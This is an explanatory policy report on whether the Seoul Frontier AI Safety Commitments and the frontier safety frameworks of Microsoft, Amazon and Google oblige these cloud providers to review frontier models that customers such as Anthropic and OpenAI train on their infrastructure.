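# Do the Frontier Safety Commitments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google Cover Customers' Training on Their Clouds?

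## How frontier models are trained on rented cloud infrastructure

Microsoft, Amazon and Google develop their own AI models and are also hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent them out as cloud services. Some of their largest tenants are rival developers that use these data centres to train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. In May 2024 the three companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on severe AI risks that came out of a summit in Seoul. Whether those promises cover hosted training, in which a customer trains a model on a cloud company's infrastructure, depends on their wording and on how much the cloud company knows about and controls the training, which is less than the word "host" suggests.

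### What a training run consists of

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, the program predicts the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. The developer then trains the model further on narrower material, such as good answers to questions or programming tasks that software can mark automatically. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and training can produce dangerous ones, such as the ability to give useful advice on making a pathogen, along with the ones they want. Developers save copies of the weights during training so they can test for such abilities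 before it ends.

It is hard for a developer to replace its cloud host during a training run, but much easier afterwards. Whoever has a model's weights can run it. The weights take up little space compared with the machinery that produced them, and the developer can copy them from one company's data centre to another's. In April 2026 Anthropic described Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), as its "primary training and cloud provider", but customers could buy its model Claude from Google and Microsoft as well as Amazon.

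The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Laws on frontier AI often set a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second in real training, so a run of that size would take about 8,000 years on one chip, or three months on 32,000 chips without interruptions. Newer chips are several times faster, but developers have used much of the gain to make their runs bigger.

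The chips also need very fast connections. Each chip works on its own share of the calculation and must repeatedly exchange results with the others before it can continue, so a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. The Nvidia chips that AWS rents to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, share one network to keep these delays low, according to OpenAI (2025).

Frontier training requires large, costly sites. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, described data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. OpenAI has since trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to ずんこ。 (2026), in *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた*. Developers often rent because of the upfront cost of building and because large operators can run such sites more cheaply. The expense also keeps the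 number of tenants small. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to affect only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A cloud company that wanted to review frontier training would therefore have only a few very large accounts to examine.

### What a developer rents, and who controls it

Frontier developers typically rent infrastructure as a service, meaning raw computing capacity on which the customer runs its own software. For a large training run, the developer reserves a cluster well in advance. The cloud company provides the building, installs the chips and network, supplies power and cooling, and hands over access. The developer's engineers then load their own training program and data, start the run, restart it after faults and save the weights. The cloud company replaces broken machines and meters usage, but it has no part in deciding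 what the model learns or which tests it has to pass.

A managed fine-tuning service leaves the customer much less to do. Fine-tuning is additional training of a finished model, such as to make it answer in a firm's house style, and it usually needs a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. The customer picks a model, uploads a file of examples and starts the job, and the cloud company's software does the training. The altered weights normally stay inside the service, where the customer can use but not download them, although models with openly published weights are a common exception.

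| | Reserved training cluster | Managed fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The cloud company owns and maintains it | The cloud company owns and maintains it |
| Training software | The customer chooses and runs it | The cloud company runs it and offers a few settings |
| Data | The customer collects it and controls access | The customer uploads it to the cloud company's service |
| Weights | The customer controls them and can take them elsewhere | The service usually keeps them |

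Some services fall between the two columns, such as those where the cloud company supplies the scheduling software and the customer brings its own model and code. Heim and colleagues treat such platforms like raw infrastructure if customers can use the hardware flexibly enough, but they exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider.

During hosted training, the model's weights are held on disks and chips that the cloud company owns and guards, but the customer controls the accounts and usually the encryption keys. The cloud company therefore learns little about the model from possessing the hardware. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that cloud companies probably had enough billing and hardware data to recognise a large training run and estimate its size. They also judged that the companies could not establish what kind of data had been used,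 or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

A cloud provider may also see only part of a developer's work. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering that the company has built its own software layer for distributing jobs across different makes of chip at different cloud companies. Experiments, later training stages and tests of the same model could therefore take place with different providers, none of which would have the full record, even if no single training run spans several clouds.

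### Developer, landlord and seller

A cloud company can develop its own models, rent out computing power for training other companies' models, and sell access to those models. Arguments about its safety duties go wrong when they confuse these roles. Amazon develops the Nova models, rents Anthropic the computing power for much of its training, and sells access to finished Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. If a new model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, what Amazon would do about it may depend on which role it has.

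When Amazon trains a new Nova model, it can test the model itself because it has the weights. Its staff decide when to test, and after a bad result Amazon can add safeguards, withhold the model or stop the training.

While a Claude model is still in training on Amazon's chips, Anthropic has to test it or give someone else access to do so. Amazon learns the result if Anthropic shares it. Because Amazon controls the hardware, it could in principle refuse capacity or cut it off, subject to its contract. But cutting off capacity would not make the model safer, and Anthropic could continue training elsewhere from the last saved copy of the weights.

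Amazon can test a finished Claude model by prompting it, as any customer can, and can decline to offer it on Bedrock or remove it later. But by then the model has already been trained, and Google and Microsoft sell it too.

A promise by Amazon to test "its models" would plainly cover Nova. It is harder to argue that the phrase covers another developer's model that Amazon sells, and harder still to argue that it covers a model a customer is still training on Amazon's cloud. A company can also draw the line between developer and cloud provider in a way that benefits itself. Heim and colleagues wanted oversight to include computing power that a company supplies to its own AI teams, so that no company could avoid the rules by labelling the use internal.

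### Which developers train where in late 2026

In 2024, Heim and colleagues named the main partnerships as OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Both developers have since spread their work across more cloud providers, including some other than these three.

Amazon is the best-documented host of Anthropic's training. In its April announcement, Anthropic said it uses over one million Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude" (serving a model means running it to answer users), and it secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. Its spending is more evenly spread across providers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus commits it to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. These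 figures cover computing in general, and the same chips can train a model one month and serve it the next, so a large contract with Google or Microsoft is weak evidence of how much training happens there.

Anthropic is also building up other sources of computing capacity. It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX under terms that extend into 2029, and it has begun leasing its own data centres, which partners will manage. Forlini writes that the leases are meant to make Anthropic less dependent on suppliers that are also its competitors. A review by Amazon, Google or Microsoft would not cover training that moves to those sites.

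OpenAI's most prominent training run of 2026 took place outside the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In November Oracle described its campus at Abilene, Texas, as the place "where Astra-6 was trained", evidently a reference to GPT-6 Astra. Even thorough reviews by the three companies of training on their own clouds would have missed it. Microsoft calls itself OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" in the April 2026 amendment to their agreement, but the terms listed under that heading concern where OpenAI's products ship, and the phrase does not establish where OpenAI trains.

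There is clearer evidence that OpenAI rents Amazon's cloud for training. The $38 billion contract of November 2025 gives OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips for work that ranges from answering ChatGPT users to "training next generation models", though it does not identify a model that OpenAI has trained on them. In February 2026 the companies expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years, with about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The stated uses were two products for business customers and "other advanced workloads" (OpenAI, 2026), which suggests that the expansion is more for running models than for training them.

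News reports often fail to distinguish these arrangements from the sale of finished models. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that Google Cloud would offer OpenAI's models, and recalled that Amazon had announced plans to "host" them in April. In both cases the cloud company sells access to a model that already exists. Google can list OpenAI's models in a catalogue even if OpenAI has never trained anything on Google's chips. The same is true of the expanded partnership with AWS that OpenAI (2026) announced on 1 December, which brings cybersecurity models to Bedrock along with credits and engineering support for customers. A headline about a "partnership" is not evidence of hosted training unless the article mentions training.

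### Landlords that are also shareholders and rivals

The cloud providers also invest in the developers that rent from them. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and owns about 5% of it. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own shares in Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, under agreements from the spring of 2026, Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares and Amazon bought about $5.0 billion. The agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, but each company can waive its own cap. Amazon has promised to invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, in steps of $5 billion that depend on computing capacity milestones.

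A cloud provider that invests in a customer and sells its models has a financial reason to let that customer's training continue. If Amazon interrupted a Claude training run on safety grounds, it would risk its cloud revenue from Anthropic, the value of its stake in the company, and a product it sells on Bedrock.

Anthropic has its own commercial reason to keep its cloud providers from inspecting its work. Its prospectus warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and that they may "gain insight" into its business that would help them compete, Forlini reports. A safety review would require far more sensitive information than a provider learns from billing and capacity planning. Anthropic could object to sharing that information with Amazon or Google, which make the competing models Nova and Gemini, even if it had nothing dangerous to hide.

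Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is unusual because Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models that do not come from hosting them. According to OpenAI, the October 2025 agreement preserved Microsoft's rights to its model architecture and weights, and freed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) alone or with others. Since the April 2026 amendment, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. Microsoft may therefore have a better legal claim to examine a model that OpenAI trained in Oracle's data centres than Amazon has, as a cloud provider, to examine a Claude model trained in Amazon's own.

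## What the Seoul commitments require of the companies that signed

Nothing in the Seoul commitments requires Microsoft, Amazon or Google to review a model that a customer trains on their clouds. The companies promised to manage severe risks from "their frontier AI models and systems", and no clause mentions infrastructure, hosting or customers. Some of the wording is loose, though, and the most plausible broad reading comes fairly close to covering a model like Claude, which Amazon hosts during training and later sells.

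The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit they ran together. The UK government published the official text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, holds a plain-text copy under the same title. The commitments are easy to confuse with the Seoul Declaration, a separate document that the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the same day. The Australian government reproduces the declaration in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

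### The text

In the opening sentence of the commitments, the companies "undertake to develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". They also promise to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework, a company's rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. The word "their" largely rules out customers' models, since a model that Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips is Anthropic's in any ordinary sense.

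The companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Amazon could therefore extend its framework to customers' training on its cloud at any time without renegotiating the commitments.

The commitments then list eight "current best practices", this time without the word "their". The companies affirm that they will carry out "internal and external red-teaming of frontier AI models and systems" (deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails). Those words alone could include a customer's model, but a company can do "internal" red-teaming only on a model it has, and it was hardly current practice in May 2024 for cloud companies to attack customers' unfinished models.

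The security item on the same list fits hosted training better. The companies promise to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" without saying whose weights, and a customer's partly trained weights on Amazon's disks fit that description. However, Amazon would keep this promise by protecting the weights from thieves and from its own staff, which is, if anything, a reason for it to see less of the customer's model.

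The main body consists of eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes": managing risks (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII).

| Paragraph | What each company promises | Whose models |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | "their frontier models or systems" |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and to monitor how close a model is to them | "a model or system" |
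| III | To explain how it will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights | No owner named |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it | "their model or system", later "a model or system" |
| V | To keep improving its ability to do all this | As in I to IV |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company | As in I to V |
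| VII | To publish how it implements the promises, with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive details, and to share more with trusted actors such as its home government | As in I to VI |
| VIII | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and the company's adherence to its framework | "their AI models and systems" |

Paragraph II leaves each company to set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others. If Amazon did review a Claude training run, the commitments don't specify whether Amazon's threshold or Anthropic's should apply. That omission makes sense if the drafters pictured a single company testing its own model. There were no common thresholds to use instead. On the summit's last day, 27 countries and the EU set out only an ambition to develop them, according to the law firm Freshfields.

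The definition at the end narrows the promises further, to frontier models and systems, which have to "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition gives no FLOP figure. A cloud company can probably estimate the size of a training run, but it can't measure a model's capabilities from billing records.

A training cluster is not itself a frontier "system", since it performs no tasks until someone runs a model on it, but a product built around another company's model may well be one. If Microsoft builds an assistant on an OpenAI model, the assistant is arguably Microsoft's own system, and Microsoft would have to assess it. That assessment would concern the finished product, regardless of where OpenAI trained the model.

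Statements from the time support the narrow reading. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), ministers described frameworks on how companies would measure the risks "of their frontier AI models". In the same release, Tom Lue of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spoke of best practices "among leading developers". The idea of a framework also came from developers. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, several AI companies had been publishing protocols for evaluating their own models since September 2023.

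### Could a wider reading work?

Under paragraph I, a risk assessment should consider the capabilities of models and "the context in which they are developed and deployed". "They" refers to the company's own models, so a developer considers context when it assesses its own work. A rented data centre is part of the context in which Claude is developed, so Anthropic, which also signed, should consider that Claude's weights are on Amazon's machines and who might reach them there. Amazon should do the same for Nova. The phrase would give Amazon a duty towards Claude only if the commitments also made the host of a training run responsible for assessing it.

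Paragraph IV contains the promise that drew the most attention, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company can't keep the risks below its thresholds. "A model" here seems to mean one of the company's own, although the phrase alone could mean anyone's. The two sentences before it concern "their model or system" and "their systems and models", and the thresholds are the ones the company has set under paragraph II. Even if the promise covered anyone's model, it would apply to a customer's model only if the cloud company develops or deploys that model, and the commitments don't define either verb.

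"Develop" is the harder of the two words to extend to a cloud company's work. The company's engineers might plan a cluster with the customer's engineers, tune the network for a particular training run, and adapt the customer's software to chips the cloud company designed. This work affects how quickly and cheaply the model trains, but it doesn't determine what the model learns. Nor does it enable the cloud company to do what paragraphs I to III expect of a developer, such as assessing the model's capabilities or modifying its behaviour. If the cloud company chose training data, designed the training tasks or shared ownership of the model, the two companies would be developing it jointly, and "their model" would fit both.

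"Deploy" is easier to interpret. When Amazon offers Claude on Bedrock, it gives customers a working model and earns money from their use of it, which most people would call deployment. On this reading, Amazon has promised not to sell a Claude model whose risks exceed Amazon's thresholds.

That view could extend to training. Paragraph I covers the whole lifecycle, including training "as appropriate", so if selling Claude makes it one of Amazon's frontier models, Amazon might have to begin its assessment while Anthropic is still training the model. This is the best argument for a wider scope, but it has two weak steps. It assumes that models a company sells but did not develop count as "their" models, although the opening undertaking refers to companies that develop *and* deploy. It also assumes that assessment during training is appropriate for a seller without access to the weights, and the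 commitments leave that decision to Amazon.

The argument also has an odd result, because the duty would fall on companies that sell a model and not on those that only host its training. Microsoft sells Claude, so it would have to assess Claude models trained on Amazon's chips. Amazon would have no duty regarding a customer's model that it never offered on Bedrock, however dangerous the training run.

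The general aim of the commitments doesn't create a duty covering customers' training. The companies made their promises "in furtherance of safe and trustworthy AI", but what they undertook was to act "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments", and the aim explains why they did so. A stated purpose can help a reader choose between two meanings of an unclear word, but it can't add a duty the text leaves out. One could argue that supplying the computing power for a dangerous model doesn't further safe AI, and this has some force as a moral argument. But if the aim alone could create a duty, it would bind chip makers and electricity companies as much as cloud providers.

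### No one to enforce the promises

The commitments are voluntary by their own description. They set up no body to check compliance and no penalty for breach. Paragraph VI relies on each company's internal governance, and a company could comply with paragraph VIII by explaining that outsiders play no part. The only firm deadline required the companies to publish their frameworks by the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

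An earlier promise had already shown that such pledges guarantee little. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that four developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their systems to testing before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's release but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

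The lack of an enforcer also affects the wider readings, because no court or panel will rule on whether Amazon "deploys" Claude within the meaning of paragraph IV. Each company applies its own interpretation, which it sets out in its framework. Legislation now uses these frameworks as a source and point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries.

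### Which tenants and suppliers signed

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported four more signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. The table below combines those dates with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories had published, as it stood in late 2025.

| | Signed May 2024 | Joined February 2025 |
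|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) | |
| Had not published one | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The two most important cloud customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are both in the first row. When Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic's own Seoul commitments cover the training. OpenAI's commitments likewise cover whatever it trains there. This is the best defence of the commitments' narrow scope. If every frontier developer signs and keeps its commitments, a second commitment from the cloud provider adds a check but doesn't cover any training that would otherwise be left out.

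Mistral and Inflection had signed the commitments without producing the framework they call for. Developers outside the twenty signatories, such as China's DeepSeek or a start-up founded since the list last grew, have made no Seoul commitments. If one of them rented a frontier-scale cluster from Google, neither company would have a Seoul commitment that covered the run. Some cloud providers haven't signed either, including Oracle, at whose Texas campus OpenAI evidently trained GPT-6 Astra. Even if the commitments had covered hosting, only OpenAI's would have applied to that run.

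Nvidia, which signed the commitments, had as strong a reason as any signatory to read them as covering infrastructure, because most of its business is supplying the chips that others use for training. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which Nvidia published, describes a method for scoring the risks of the company's own AI products. The products listed are model files, software containers, web services for querying a model, and AI systems embedded in things like robots and vehicles. The list does not include chips or clusters.

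Simkin and colleagues add that Nvidia has no frontier models under development. They define a frontier model as one that *exceeds* the most advanced models in existence, a stricter test than Seoul's "match or exceed". They mention know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity, but only for heavy users of a model. The closest they come to addressing customers' training is a plan to restrict fine-tuning of frontier models without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, an Nvidia service for adapting finished models. None of this would apply to a developer that buys 100,000 Nvidia chips and trains a model from scratch. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the narrow reading, so its document proves little about what the drafters meant, but it shows that a supplier of infrastructure could sign without accepting any duty over what its customers train.

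### Later pledges and Amazon's position

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, has the widest wording of any pledge since Seoul. The signatories affirm "responsibility and accountability for all actors in the AI ecosystem", according to each actor's role (full text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A company that hosts frontier training is clearly one of those actors. But the declaration doesn't define a host's role, and its specific duties apply to policy makers and "developers of frontier models".

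The developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down "model operations within their control, including during training and internal use". Microsoft signed and develops models, but it would be a stretch to treat a customer's training run as within its control because it can physically switch off the cluster. The duty applies to companies as developers, and Microsoft controls the machines without operating the customer's model. That reading would also achieve little, because Microsoft can already stop the run and would still have no duty to find out whether it should.

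The signatories also commit, throughout a model's lifecycle, to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise. If an authority later wrote a standard for companies that host training, Microsoft would already have promised to follow it.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid its groundwork, but it does not amend them. It also has the same weakness. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

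Google did not sign the joint declaration, according to Stanciuc, and Amazon is on neither official list of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page, so Amazon and Google could still join.

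Other pledges from 2026 add little on hosting:

- The New Delhi commitments of February concern publishing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, as Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported.
- The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of September came from 21 countries and the European Commission, and companies were not party to it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
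- President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord the same month. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of which concern how a company runs itself.
- The Dumfries House Principles of December are ten principles for "responsible development". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described them as commitments by developers and named Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

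The main safety promises to which anyone can hold Amazon still date from 2024 and early 2025. They are the Seoul commitments and the framework Amazon published. At Seoul, its general counsel, David Zapolsky, said companies should be transparent about "how they are managing potential risks of frontier models". Amazon also backed a reporting tool that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched in February 2025 so that developers could describe their safety practices, MLex reported. LaCasse does not name Amazon among the Dumfries House signatories, but lists only some of them.

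## Which models the Microsoft, Amazon and Google frameworks cover

The Microsoft, Amazon and Google safety frameworks don't require the companies to test models that customers train on their clouds. Each framework sets rules for the models its company develops. Only Microsoft's also has a rule for models developed by others, which applies when Microsoft does a large amount of further training on one.

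The details still matter for hosted training because some clauses, read in isolation, would cover a customer's model. The steps that follow a bad test result also show how much a cloud company could achieve by extending its framework to its customers.

### Microsoft's framework and its link to the law

The current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026. It says that it "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", where "first party" means that Microsoft is the developer. This is its most direct statement of scope, and it appears only in an appendix, under two risks for which Microsoft is still developing tests.

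The main text is less clear. Microsoft refers there to its "most capable AI models", but the trigger for testing is "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", with the EU's AI Act and laws from California and New York given as examples. "Applicable laws" probably means laws that give Microsoft duties regarding a particular model, since Microsoft can hardly have meant to include every frontier model that these laws regulate, whoever made it. Today Microsoft would mainly have such duties as a developer. If a legislature made cloud companies responsible for frontier models that their customers train, those models might come under Microsoft's framework without any change to its text.

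Microsoft first screens each model in scope with a "leading indicator assessment", a set of standard tests of general ability. The tests cover general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities as precursors of dangerous ones, which the tests don't measure directly, so a model that does poorly doesn't need the more resource-intensive specialised tests. To keep the screening hard enough, Microsoft uses only tests on which the best models typically score below 70%.

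Microsoft screens a model at four points:

- during pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text
- after pre-training
- after post-training, the narrower training that follows
- before deployment

It then repeats the screening at least every six months.

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment for five dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with destructive cyberattacks, the ability to do expert work such as AI research without supervision, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation of people. The testers must bring out the model's full ability, for instance by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task or connecting it to suitable tools. They rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical, though Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for loss of control and manipulation.

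A model rated low or medium can go ahead with ordinary safeguards. A high or critical rating requires further review and stronger protection, followed by a retest. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can.

Microsoft could do the same for a customer's model only if the customer gave Microsoft working copies, starting during pre-training, and let Microsoft alter them for some of the tests.

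### What changed between Microsoft's two versions

The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), used different triggers and a different timetable.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers screening | Microsoft is aiming for frontier capabilities or expects them, or pre-training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP | The model falls under frontier requirements in applicable laws, or Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned it |
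| When Microsoft screens | During and after pre-training, and before deployment | At the same points, and also after post-training |
| When it repeats the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risks change materially |
| Dangers it tracks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and manipulation |
| When it reviews the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

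Microsoft says in its 2026 change log that it revised the framework mainly because of new rules in Europe, California and New York. One of the changes it lists is "aligning the scope" of the framework with regulation.

For hosted training, the important change in Microsoft's 2026 version is that it drops the FLOP trigger. In 2025 Microsoft promised to screen "any model pre-trained using more than 10^26 FLOPs". That version almost certainly didn't cover customers' training either, because the surrounding text concerned "Microsoft's most advanced models". But the clause itself didn't say who had to own the model, so a large enough training run by a customer on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would have met it literally, and a small amendment would have been enough to cover such runs. A cloud company can probably estimate a run's FLOPs from its own records. To extend the 2026 version to customers,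 Microsoft would first have to establish which laws apply to a customer's model.

The new trigger makes it easier for outsiders to tell which of Microsoft's own models the framework covers, because they can compare a model with the statutes. In 2025 the scope depended partly on what Microsoft was aiming for or expected, which outsiders couldn't check.

Microsoft's wider AI governance programme does not cover customers' training either. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to the OECD, describes internal red-teaming of high-risk models and products, and a central office that Microsoft's teams must notify of "sensitive uses", such as those affecting people's physical safety or human rights. But according to the framework, this programme applies to models and systems "developed and deployed by Microsoft", and Microsoft has neither developed nor deployed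 a model that a customer is still training.

### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

One rule in Microsoft's 2026 framework explicitly mentions third-party models. Microsoft will run its screening "when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes first- or third-party models". Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the model being fine-tuned.

Suppose a team at Microsoft takes a model whose developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The trigger is then 10²⁵ FLOP of further training. If the team uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Microsoft has to screen the result. If it uses 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this rule doesn't apply, but Microsoft would still have to screen the model if the law put it in scope.

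Developers often don't publish how much computing power they used. In that case Microsoft assumes a base of 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives:

⅓ × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The default, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is roughly what 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a little over three months. For a very large base model, it is stricter than the ordinary rule, which sets the threshold at a third of the base model's training compute. If a developer had used 10²⁶ FLOP without publishing the figure, a third would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵, ten times the default. Microsoft would therefore have to test after much less fine-tuning than if the developer had published the figure.

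The rule is most likely to matter for OpenAI's models, which Microsoft has a licence to use. If Microsoft did enough further training on one of them, it couldn't avoid screening just because OpenAI had made the original.

A start-up might instead rent a cluster on Azure and train its own frontier model from random weights with 10²⁶ FLOP. That is thirty times the default trigger, but the run isn't fine-tuning, so there is no base model from which to calculate a third. Microsoft also isn't doing the training.

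Now suppose the start-up downloads a model with openly published weights and uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it further on the same cluster. This time there is a base model, and if its developer hasn't disclosed the computing power used to train it, the fine-tuning uses six times the default trigger. The rule still doesn't apply, however much computing power the start-up uses, because the rule is limited to "when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes" a model, and here the start-up chose the data and ran the training.

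There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Heavy training can give a model new abilities, so the rule requires Microsoft to test the abilities it may have added, and Microsoft adds none by supplying chips. But a large fine-tuning run can make a model more dangerous whoever carries it out, and the rule doesn't require Microsoft to test the start-up's model, so any testing is left to the start-up.

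### Amazon's framework

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework states its scope more plainly, as "frontier models developed by Amazon", and uses much the same phrase in its central promise on deployment. It doesn't set a FLOP threshold or test score for a "frontier" model, so Amazon decides which of its models qualify.

Amazon promises to test these models during training, before deployment, and before any major update that could meaningfully increase their abilities. It tests whether a model could help a non-expert produce and use a CBRN weapon, help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable software flaws, or fully automate the development of dangerous AI models. Its methods include standard tests, red-teaming by specialists, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

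The first round of testing measures the most a model can do. If the model reaches one of Amazon's capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires more protection), Amazon adds safeguards and tests those too. Senior leaders then decide whether to launch.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model that has reached a threshold until adequate safeguards are in place, but it doesn't promise to stop training one. Extending the framework to customers would therefore have a limited effect. If Amazon replaced "developed by Amazon" with "trained on AWS" and changed nothing else, it would have to test Claude while Anthropic was training it. If Claude reached a threshold, Amazon would have to keep it off Bedrock until adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could still finish training it on Amazon's chips and sell it through Google and Microsoft.

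Amazon's statement in the framework that "all development of frontier models that occurs in AWS accounts" meets its required security standard appears to cover only Amazon's own models, although the wording would also fit Anthropic's development of Claude on AWS. The statement is in a list of measures that Amazon uses "to safeguard our frontier models". The next item on the list requires engineers to belong to the right Amazon permission groups and to log in from company-managed devices, which Amazon could hardly require of Anthropic's staff.

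Microsoft also discusses infrastructure only in connection with its own models. It says that it "operates the infrastructure on which its models will be trained and deployed" and can therefore protect them at every level. Both companies thus had their data centres in mind when they wrote their frameworks, which makes it unlikely that they left out customers' training because they overlooked their role as hosts.

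#### Amazon's current version and current models

Amazon published its framework in February 2025 and appears not to have replaced it since. It still relied on the same framework and the same three dangers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 31 October. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year but to update it only "as necessary", so it may have reviewed the text and changed nothing. Microsoft revised its framework within a year, and Google has revised its own three times since May 2024.

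Amazon's October report is just as narrow. It calls Amazon "both a developer and deployer of AI" but covers only the company's Nova models. The report mentions teams that detect abusive or fraudulent behaviour on AWS and "block or evict bad actors as needed", so Amazon already polices its cloud customers in some ways. But it doesn't say that these teams test what a customer's model can do.

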